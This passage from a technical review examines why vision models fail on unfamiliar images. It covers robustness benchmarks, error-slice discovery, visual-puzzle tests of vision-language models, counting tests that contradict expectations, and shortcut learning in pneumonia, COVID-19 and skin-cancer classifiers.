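| Glitched | 20.8 | 65.1 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 80.1 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
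| Stickers | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 19.9 | 54.1 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

Overall, the best models beat the best people by about 12 points. Most of the lead came from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best people and models did about equally well, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. By contrast, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more robust than ImageNet networks on nearly every distortion they tried.

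The human scores are less certain than they appear in the table. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. The overall "best person" score is the average of the best scores on each distortion, not any one participant's score.

### Real generalisation or familiar pictures

Li and colleagues conclude that models have become much better at handling unexpected images, but the test can only show this if its distortions are rare in the training data.

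Besides their search for ImageNet-C's distortions, the researchers offer two measurements. First, models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar, because the researchers chose difficult distortions and then adjusted their strength, and even a familiar distortion can be hard if it hides enough of the object. Second, they used the features of a CLIP model to calculate a statistical distance between image collections. LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40, so LAION-C is further away on average, but LAION could still contain some similar images. They don't report searching LAION for mosaics or glitched pictures. Their glitch effect is modelled on a public program for making glitched pictures, so there are probably some on the web.

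A further experiment suggests that any such pictures were too few to teach the models much. Li and colleagues took a large CLIP model trained on two billion LAION images and trained it further on about 336,000 pictures with the six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, and on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. A model that had already learned to handle these distortions would have had less to gain. The experiment also shows that most of the pictures still contained enough information to classify them. (The paper's tables disagree about the model's starting scores on shapes and stickers, so the gains on those two are uncertain.)

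A model can score well without web data. One vision transformer trained only on an extended version of ImageNet scored 47.1%, about the same as the average person. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was no more robust on ImageNet-C than standard ImageNet models. If training on blurred and noisy web images had made that test easy for CLIP, it would probably have been more robust than those models.

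These results suggest that the models really do generalise, but some of this generalisation relies on methods that people don't use. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify such pictures from the remaining background. This shortcut works because the backgrounds still match the objects. The two EVA models also learned partly by filling in hidden pieces of images, which may have prepared them for shapes and stickers even if they had never seen either.

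The models' mistakes also differ from people's. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A model and a person agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right half the time, they will agree on 50% of the pictures by chance. If they agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The models' κ values ranged from about 0 to 0.4, where 1 would mean that the model and the person made errors on exactly the same pictures.

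Training the same model with and without such distorted images would be a more direct test, as it was for renditions. Engineers may care less about whether a distortion is strange than about whether it will occur in use. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) has a language model choose distortions that suit a particular field.

### Searching for groups of errors

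Every test so far depends on someone guessing what would be difficult for the model. Slice discovery instead uses a program to search a model's errors for groups of images with something in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by a chosen amount, and whose images are similar enough for a person to interpret the group. The search needs images that the model hasn't trained on, since large networks make few errors on their training data.

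Suppose the rule that labels animals on grass as cows and animals on sand as camels is tested on 1,000 held-out pictures with the same mixture as the training set, and it gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 4%. A slice discovery program could find that the rule mislabels every cow on sand and every camel on grass, which would expose the shortcut even if nobody had suspected it.

Domino, a method from 2022, groups a model's failures by their CLIP features and then picks a description for each group from a prepared list of phrases. HiBug2 (2025) instead starts by generating visual attributes that suit the task and labeling the images with them, then searches for combinations of attributes with many errors. This makes the groups easier to understand, but HiBug2 can't find a problem that none of its attributes describe. Methods that rely on CLIP's features may also miss differences that CLIP represents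 poorly, such as whether a cat is to the left or right of a dog.

*GH-ESD* (2025) works on parts of images, for tasks such as finding every object in a street scene. It scores how well each part fits a hypothesis and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. This avoids sorting the parts into fixed groups, which are sensitive to noise. *VISLIX* (2025) lets people explore such errors themselves and search for images by typing a description.

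*CB-SLICE* (2026) trains an additional model that represents an image through named concepts, such as "sand" or "hooves". It can distinguish groups in which the concepts are wrong from groups in which they are right but form a rare combination. For a cow on a beach, this would help show whether the model failed to detect the cow or had not learned to handle a cow and sand together. The extra model requires more computation. *CB-SLICE* also proposes a criterion for choosing how many groups to look for, which researchers often set by rule of thumb.

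None of these methods can find errors on pictures that nobody has collected, and held-out images usually have the same gaps as the training set. If the test set has no cows on sand or camels on grass, for example, a model that tells the two animals apart by background makes no errors for these methods to group.

### Rendered scenes

Computer graphics can produce images that the training data lacks. Tools such as 3DB and PUG render a scene repeatedly while changing one factor at a time, such as the object's angle, the lighting or the background, which is seldom possible with real photographs. If a model recognises a chair from the front but not from below, and nothing else has changed, the angle must be the cause.

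*Objaverse* (2022), a large collection of 3D models, includes a simple test of this kind. Its makers rendered each object from 12 random angles on a plain background. A network was far more likely to recognise an object from at least one of the 12 angles than from a single random angle. They concluded that unusual angles severely reduce accuracy, probably because photographers rarely take pictures from behind or below.

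The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the second score requires the network to be right only once in 12 attempts. If a network had a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, whatever the angle, it would be right at least once for 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% of objects. Comparing a fixed front view with other fixed views would avoid this problem.

Rendered objects also look different from photographs, so a network may fail because of the rendering itself. Comparing two rendered views partly controls for this, but the same change might still matter less in a photograph. And a renderer can vary only what its designers have modelled. If they haven't modelled rusty chairs or wet streets, the test can't show whether a network fails on them.

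## Tests of single visual abilities in vision-language models

Most of the test sets so far ask a model to name an object, which takes several visual abilities at once. If a model mislabels a chair seen from below, it may have missed the chair's outline, misjudged its orientation or failed to match it with the chairs in its training data. Vision-language models can answer questions about almost anything in a picture, so researchers can give them a simpler task, such as tracing a line, counting blocks or saying which of two objects is higher.

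### Children's puzzles

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, collected 388 picture puzzles that need little language or knowledge. They took the types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar pictures. Two experts had to agree on each answer. The 22 types form four groups:

- **Fine discrimination** (eight types), such as finding the shadow that matches a figure.
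- **Tracking** (five types), such as following a line through a tangle or a maze.
- **Spatial perception** (five types), such as counting stacked blocks when some are hidden.
- **Pattern recognition** (four types), such as working out how a shape rotates from one picture to the next.

Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. When the test was released in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. The best open model scored 22.2%. These scores don't cover models released later in 2026. The table gives accuracy in percent on seven of the types.

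| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Doubao-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 11.1 |
| Connect the lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 2.6 |
| Count 3D blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Find the same | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 26.5 |
| Find the shadow | 100 | 54.4 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Paper folding | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 25.0 |
| Rotation patterns | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

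Each type has fewer than 18 questions on average, so one or two answers can change a score noticeably. Even so, the models have quite different weaknesses. Gemini answered most of the "lines observation" questions correctly, while several other models scored zero, so at least one model of this kind can do the puzzle.

The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 at one school, with 20 children in each age group. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. The paper's claim that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly" is therefore an exaggeration.

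Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they lose detail when they turn shapes into words. In its written reasoning, for example, Gemini described a line as curving down and to the left, then switched to another line at a crossing. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers also had three image generators draw their solutions to 280 of the puzzles. The best got 18.3% right, and all three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. These were different models, so the result doesn't refute the explanation, but drawing solutions instead of describing them wasn't enough to solve most of the puzzles.

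Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KidVis*, used ten categories of task with 50 multiple-choice questions each:

- counting body parts
- reading clocks
- counting objects in cluttered scenes
- finding hidden figures
- finding numbers in order in a scrambled grid
- judging spatial orientation
- completing pictures
- visual reasoning
- assembling jigsaws
- tracing paths

GPT-5 scored 67.33 out of 100 and children aged six and seven averaged 95.32, though the researchers tested only three children. GPT-5 scored lowest on tracking, at 48.

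*KidVis* also reports that larger models were hardly better. The score of Qwen3-VL, an open family, rose from 34.31 with 4 billion parameters (weights) to 38.58 with 8 billion, then fell to 36.27 with 30 billion. The paper calls this a "Scaling Law Paradox", but a fall of two points on a test of 500 questions could be chance. In the Baby Vision test, larger versions of the same family mostly did better, scoring 13.1% at 8 billion parameters, 17.4% at 32 billion and 22.2% at 235 billion, though the gains were small for such large increases in size.

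*KidVis* suggests that tracking is poor because vision transformers break up continuous lines when they cut an image into patches. If so, the cause is the models' design, not a lack of training images. The puzzle scores can't confirm or rule this out, because the models differ in both design and training data. Chen and colleagues also collected 1,400 similar puzzles to study the effect of further training, but testing this explanation would require changing a model's design while keeping its training images the same.

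### Matching the practice to the test

A puzzle can need more than one ability. To count partly hidden blocks, for instance, a model has to find the blocks, infer their depth and keep a count. Each task in *KidVis* is designed to combine two abilities. A model may also fail a puzzle because its training contained few similar questions, even if its image encoder works well.

Chowdhury, Mai and colleagues (2025) designed *AVA-Bench* to avoid both problems. They divided 218,000 image-question pairs among 14 abilities, including counting, locating objects, judging depth, and recognising colours and textures. For each ability, they froze an image encoder and trained the connector and a small language model to answer that kind of question. The training and test questions covered the same kinds of objects and range of answers, so unfamiliar questions could not explain a poor score.

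The test of position shows why it helps to isolate an ability. Each picture had a red box around one object and a blue box around another, and the task was to determine, for example, whether the object in the red box was above and to the left of the other. All the encoders did about equally well. Without the boxes, their results differed, and their ranking closely matched how well they could locate objects. A model that gets "left of" wrong may therefore be able to compare positions but have failed to find the objects.

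CLIP was among the encoders that did well with boxes, but Kamath and colleagues found CLIP models close to chance when choosing between captions that differed only in the position they described. The two results are compatible, because CLIP's features can contain positions even if its training captions rarely included the words for them. The boxed version is also much easier, since a model only has to compare two coloured rectangles and had been trained on about 9,900 examples.

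Encoders trained with text did better at reading words in pictures than those trained without it. The captions may not be the reason, because the encoders also differed in their training objectives and in the images they originally learned from. Chowdhury and colleagues matched the training and test data only for the readout.

### Pictures that contradict expectations

A model should not be able to answer a fair counting test without looking at the picture. For their main experiment, Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by adding a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered set.

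| Test | Correct answers | Usual but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals with one extra | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Stars and stripes of flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Marks in one odd cell of a grid | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The average overstates the models' ability because the illusions were yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, and half of those pictures were unaltered. Without the illusion questions, the average falls to 11.4%.

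The pictures were clear enough for people, who counted the altered animals' legs correctly 93.75% of the time after looking for two seconds. Tripling the width of the images raised the models' accuracy by less than three points.

Four of the five models answered "three" for an Adidas shoe with four stripes. They may have been unable to make out the fourth stripe, or the familiar brand may have determined their answer. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show which explanation is right, because a model could get those right by recognising the brand and recalling its usual number of stripes. The errors were concentrated on one number, which suggests that the models expected it, but a model that can't count might also give the usual number as a guess.

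Removing the background gives better evidence. Vo and colleagues cut the altered object out of its surroundings, or redrew it so that it no longer resembled the original, and asked the same questions. Average accuracy rose by 21 points to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. If the models could not detect a fourth stripe, hiding the rest of the shoe should not have helped much. Counting may be easier in a simpler picture, but that alone would not explain why the usual answers became so much rarer.

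Expectation doesn't account for all the errors, though. The share of wrong answers other than the usual one rose from 7.25% to 26.74%. Only about half of the usual answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones. The models also seem to have had trouble counting, which expectation had partly hidden.

Some of these expectations probably come from text. A language model can learn from text alone that the American flag has 13 stripes. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, accuracy fell by a further 4.49 points. Larger open models also gave the usual answer more often. Its share rose from 52.56% to 67.94% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, perhaps because the larger one had memorised more facts. But a printed name such as "Adidas" may also prompt a model to use what it learned from pictures of shoes, so neither result shows that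 the expectation came from text. To separate the sources, researchers would need to connect language models trained on different texts to the same image encoder.

An expectation can also come from the picture itself. The researchers invented a regular pattern for each grid and made one cell break it. In 56.02% of their errors on these grids, the models gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested. They can't have memorised that number from their training data.

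### Worked examples in the prompt

If a model can count but relies instead on a prior, an expectation it learned in training, a few solved examples in the prompt might change its answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to distinguish the two causes in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. In-context learning means giving a model examples with its question, without changing its weights.

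The researchers tested counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. Of their 1,160 main pictures, 650 were normal and 510 were ones in which the usual answer was wrong, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. They balanced the answers in the examples as far as possible so that a model couldn't do better by favouring one.

With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the normal ones. A version with 32 billion parameters gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture.

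The examples may have made the models expect strange pictures as well as look more carefully. A second experiment avoided this problem by using no examples. The researchers identified the parts of the model's internal image that represented an animal's identity, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered a question about the animal's legs. Counting accuracy on normal and altered pictures together rose by 14.2 points in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and from 40.9% to 58.8% in a version of Gemma 4. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts worked less well, so information about the animal's identity seems to interfere with counting its legs.

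The examples helped little when counting was difficult. They helped less on altered animals with four or five legs than on those with fewer. On pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which gave the models no usual number to recall, the examples had an inconsistent effect, and the models did worse with them for 10 and 15 shapes. On normal animals, the two larger models lost 6 to 7 points at counting. The examples may have led them to count the legs, sometimes incorrectly, instead of recalling the usual number.

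Vo and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they gave them just two examples, a normal animal and a five-legged one. GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%. Then they added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 reached 60.81%, though some of its correct answers may be guesses, because five is an obvious answer if four is ruled out. With the hint, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13.04% of the time, down from 97.25% at first, but most of its answers were now other wrong numbers, and it was right only 8.30% of the time.

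### From the image encoder to the answer

Prompts and edited pictures test the whole model. To find where the model loses information, researchers compare the information in the image encoder's features with the model's answers. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the language model was the main weakness.

Vo and colleagues also trained readouts at later stages of the small open model that could not tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The readouts' accuracy fell only from 95.26% on the encoder's features to 91.24% after the connector and 89.08% in the last layer of the language model. They interpret this decline as a sign that the language model's knowledge increasingly distorts the visual information. But most of the information apparently remained in the last layer, so the largest failure came when the model turned its features into an answer.

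The readouts may not have relied entirely on legs. The researchers made the five-legged animals by having an image generator add a leg to a finished picture, and this edit could have left traces that a trained readout can detect. The readouts also succeeded on plain rectangles, so the encoder can probably represent a difference between four and five, but the animal pictures may still contain such traces. Wang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by generating or regenerating their normal pictures with the same image generator.

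In other models, a lot of information is lost earlier, at the connector. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a readout to recognise closely related species and aircraft types from the features of DINOv2, the encoder that learned without captions. The readout was right 66.3% of the time before the connector and 25.67% after it. A complete model built this way would have trouble naming a bird species even though the encoder's features contain much of the necessary detail. A better connector might help more than training DINOv2 on more bird photographs.

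### Working through a four-striped shoe

Suppose a model answers "three" when asked how many stripes are on a four-striped shoe. The ability to count the stripes is absent if the encoder's features don't distinguish three stripes from four. It is unread if the features do distinguish them but the rest of the model can't use that difference. It is overridden if the model can count such stripes but the familiar three-stripe logo changes its answer.

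| Test | Absent | Unread | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new readout to tell three stripes from four | Near chance | Accurate | Accurate |
| Ask the whole model to count four plain bars | Usually wrong | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| Mask the shoe and leave the stripes | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Large gain |
| Put correctly counted logos in the prompt | Little or no gain | Perhaps some gain | Large gain |

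The plain bars need to be as small and faint as the stripes on the shoe, because an encoder may register large bars but lose small ones. The readout needs equal numbers of edited pictures with three and four stripes, so that it can't use traces of editing to tell them apart. It should also be tested on brands that were not in its training pictures. A readout's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because another readout trained on more examples might still recover the count.

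A real model can have more than one of these problems. The small open model that Vo and colleagues tested seems to have partly failed to read the number of legs and partly overridden what it read. Cropping the animal pictures to the legs reduced the share of "four" answers for five-legged animals from 99.43% to 78.30%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 49.71% to 41.95%.

### What these tests can say about training data

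If a model's knowledge of a familiar logo overrides its count, training data must be part of the cause, because the model has no other way to learn that Adidas uses three stripes. The data may have included thousands of clear photographs of Adidas shoes, nearly all with three stripes. But it lacked exceptions, and possibly questions that made the model count the stripes instead of guessing.

If the encoder captures the information a task needs but the model fails to use it, the encoder's training images were varied enough for it to learn the relevant features. The failure may then come from gaps in the captions or practice questions, but it could equally come from a weakness in the connector or the language model. If the encoder doesn't capture the information, missing training images are only one possible cause. For example, an encoder that splits images into patches might lose a line that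 crosses several of them, even after training on millions of mazes.

Outsiders can't check these possibilities in the leading commercial models, because the developers keep the training data secret. Wang and colleagues say they had no figures for how often anything occurred in the training data of the models they tested. They treated "up" and "down" as rare directions because the datasets they took their pictures from had no examples of either. They also looked for signs of these expectations in the models' behaviour, which can show which answer a model favours but not how many pictures or sentences led it to favour that answer.

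Training data that teaches models to point at objects might help them count. Moondream, with 2 billion parameters, counted the legs of altered animals correctly 74.36% of the time in Vo and colleagues' test, compared with 4.76% for GPT-5. The larger Molmo model averaged 48.90%, and 90.11% when it marked the legs before answering. Pointing requires a model to find each leg, a skill that ordinary captions may not teach. However, these models also differ from GPT-5 in design and in the rest of their training, and Moondream's counting tool always lists the positions of the objects it finds. Measuring the effect of the pointing data would require training the same model with and without it, then comparing the two versions on plain bars as well as altered animals.

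## Failures of systems in use

When a system moves to a new hospital, the camera, the patients, the proportion who are ill and the way doctors label the images may all differ from the training data, so a lower score there has several possible causes. Retraining on the kind of images the original data lacked can help to separate these causes, provided the new images don't also add something else that was missing from that data.

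### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

Geirhos and colleagues' example of a pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH and Mount Sinai, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

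The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai's. One trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Part of these losses may come from the labels, because X-rays at Mount Sinai were labeled positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than where it was trained, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

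A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on a mixture of their images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The mixture was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did. Without using the X-rays, a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the mixture.

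Networks can easily identify where an X-ray comes from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. In a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough for the network to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

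To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the networks to rely on which hospital a patient came from, the researchers assembled five training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
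|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates widened, the network did better on new patients from those hospitals and tended to do worse on patients in Indiana. Every training set contained both hospitals and both diagnoses, so the cause must be how often each diagnosis occurred with each hospital. This is the same problem as training on cows that nearly always stand on grass, and balancing the combinations of hospital and diagnosis removed it. The loss in Indiana is less certain than the gain at the two hospitals, because Indiana had few pneumonia cases and the margins of error there are wide.

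Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### COVID-19 detectors and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this approach by combining 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH with 408 positive ones from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and images from other online sources. Any difference in style between the two sources therefore strongly predicted the diagnosis. They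 also built a second dataset from two collections of X-rays taken in one region, which they expected to contain fewer such clues.

Networks trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset and only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations. Simpler networks' scores dropped just as much. The drop also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs could not fully explain it.

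They then edited the X-rays, which carry a letter or token marking the patient's left or right side. The style of this marker differed between the sources. In one example, the researchers replaced the marker on a positive X-ray with one from a negative X-ray. The network's odds in favour of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1, a much larger change than swapping random patches of the same size usually caused. This shows that the network used the marker. But it still strongly favoured COVID-19, so it must have used other clues too, possibly including real signs of disease in the lungs.

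A good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts. For example, if more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that recognises a patient's sex can use it to score better at both.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for particular shortcuts in the data itself, using networks that could detect only one kind of clue. Image sharpness and contrast helped to predict the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of these three came from BIMCV, which also supplied the positive images for the second dataset in DeGrave and colleagues' study. The negative images in that dataset came from elsewhere, and combining two collections can create a shortcut that neither has on its own.

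Even a single institution's images can change. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier. It scored 0.76 on patients from the collection it was trained on and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which extended almost a year beyond the first.

Larger models have not removed differences in performance between groups of patients. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* reports that foundation models for chest X-rays, which learn from large general collections before engineers adapt them to a task, can have wider gaps for patients who belong to more than one group, such as Black women. It also reports that widely used X-ray collections have labelling errors and unequal numbers of patients from different groups, so it is unclear from the gaps alone which of these problems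 is responsible.

### Skin cancer on dark skin

In skin disease, researchers have gone further and retrained models on some of the missing images. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) tested three skin-cancer classifiers on 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. DeepDerm and HAM 10000 had been trained mostly on images of white patients, and ModelDerm on images of white and Asian patients. Their AUCs fell from between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original tests to between 0.56 and 0.67 on the new photographs.

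The researchers matched patients with dark skin to patients with light skin as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date. They then trained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 further on 60% of the photographs and tested them on another 20%, repeating this with 20 random divisions. They couldn't retrain ModelDerm because they had no access to its weights.

| Classifier | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
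|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |

Before retraining, DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%.

Retraining closed the gap in AUC, which is good evidence that the networks' design didn't cause it. Three training methods intended to make DeepDerm more robust without new images didn't close the gap, but this was a weak test of them. The original training images had no labels for skin tone, so the methods had to balance performance across image sources instead (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021, *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier version of the study).

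It is less clear that the missing images mattered because of skin colour. The retraining images also showed uncommon diseases and had biopsy-confirmed labels. For HAM 10000 they were a new kind of picture too, because that classifier had been trained only on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument. DeepDerm improved considerably even on light skin. Retraining a second copy of each classifier on the same number of photographs, all of light skin, would have helped to separate these effects.

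Uncommon diseases probably explain part of the original gap. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm did about equally well on light and dark skin (0.68 and 0.70). DeepDerm and HAM 10000 still did worse on dark skin, though 16 cancers are too few to measure the difference precisely.

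Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs also did worse on dark skin, with a combined AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.75 on light skin. For common diseases alone, their AUC was 0.81 on dark skin and 0.80 on light skin. Dermatologists label many training sets from photographs, so those labels may also be less accurate for dark skin. Collecting more photographs labelled in the same way would not correct this.

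### Unfamiliar skin or unfamiliar diseases

The performance gap between skin tones has persisted since these early classifiers. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which combined results from many studies, estimated that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review, reports that dark skin is still rare in the two most widely used image collections.

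Diseases missing from the training data may matter more. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the accuracy of the best algorithm in a 2019 competition fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on more varied clinical ones. Diagnoses absent from training were especially difficult.

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two effects separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 35,000 images, mostly of skin cancer and other growths on light skin. They compared its features with those of DermLIP and MONET, which were trained on dermatology images and text, and DINOv3, which was trained on general photographs. For each test, they froze the encoder and trained a new readout.

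They measured the effect of disease by comparing familiar growths with a collection dominated by other conditions, such as eczema and infections, and the effect of skin tone by using the Stanford photographs. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the individual classes, in percent. The last column gives the difference in percentage points between the highest- and lowest-scoring skin tones.

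| Encoder | Familiar growths | Unfamiliar diseases | Gap between skin tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 62 | 21 | 14 |
| DermLIP | 52 | 36 | 14 |
| MONET | 52 | 34 | 10 |
| DINOv3 | 47 | 31 | 18 |

The cancer-trained network lost 41 points on unfamiliar diseases, and Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone. But the other encoders, which hadn't specialised in cancer, also lost 16 to 18 points, so part of the loss probably reflects a harder test. The familiar images are also mostly dermoscopic, while the unfamiliar ones are ordinary photographs taken by members of the public. The gap of about 25 points between the cancer-trained network's loss and that of the other encoders is a better estimate of the effect of specialisation, though the encoders also differ in design and amount of training data.

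The skin-tone gaps are imprecise too. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and chance alone will usually produce some gap between the best and worst of three groups that small. The lightest group did worst with the cancer-trained network and the darkest did worst with DINOv3, so this test showed no consistent disadvantage for dark skin.

For each image, the researchers also found the ten images with the most similar features and measured what share showed the same kind of disease. With the cancer-trained network, this share was 42 points above chance for familiar growths but only 6 points above chance for unfamiliar diseases. DermLIP's share for the unfamiliar diseases was 23 points above chance. The cancer-trained network's features therefore barely separated diseases such as eczema and scabies, in addition to its readout having no names for them.

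This affects how much new data a repair needs. With only ten labelled images per category, a new readout on DermLIP's features reached 41%, while one on the cancer-trained features reached 19%, not far above the 14% expected by chance. Even with the full training set, the readout on the cancer-trained features still reached only 21%. Retraining the whole network might do better, but Kunwor and colleagues trained only readouts. They point out that both test collections come from the United States, so neither shows directly how the models would perform in clinics in poorer countries.

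### Animals, household objects and faces

Outside medicine, the best-known cases show large gaps but seldom isolate their cause. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained classifiers on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. The error rate more than doubled at locations missing from the training data. Each camera always photographs the same background, so unfamiliar backgrounds are a plausible cause. Differences in lighting, distance or angle probably contributed, because the error rate also more than doubled on pictures cropped to the animal.

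*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested publicly available recognition systems on photographs of household items from many countries. The systems were roughly 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. After examining the errors, the researchers suggested two reasons: some items, such as dish soap, look different in poorer homes, and others appear in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. Both reasons are consistent with a lack of such photographs in the training data, but the study didn't test this by adding them.

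In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for women with darker skin and never above 0.8% for men with lighter skin. The vendors hadn't published their training data, so the researchers could examine only public collections of faces, in which about 80 to 86% of the people had lighter skin.

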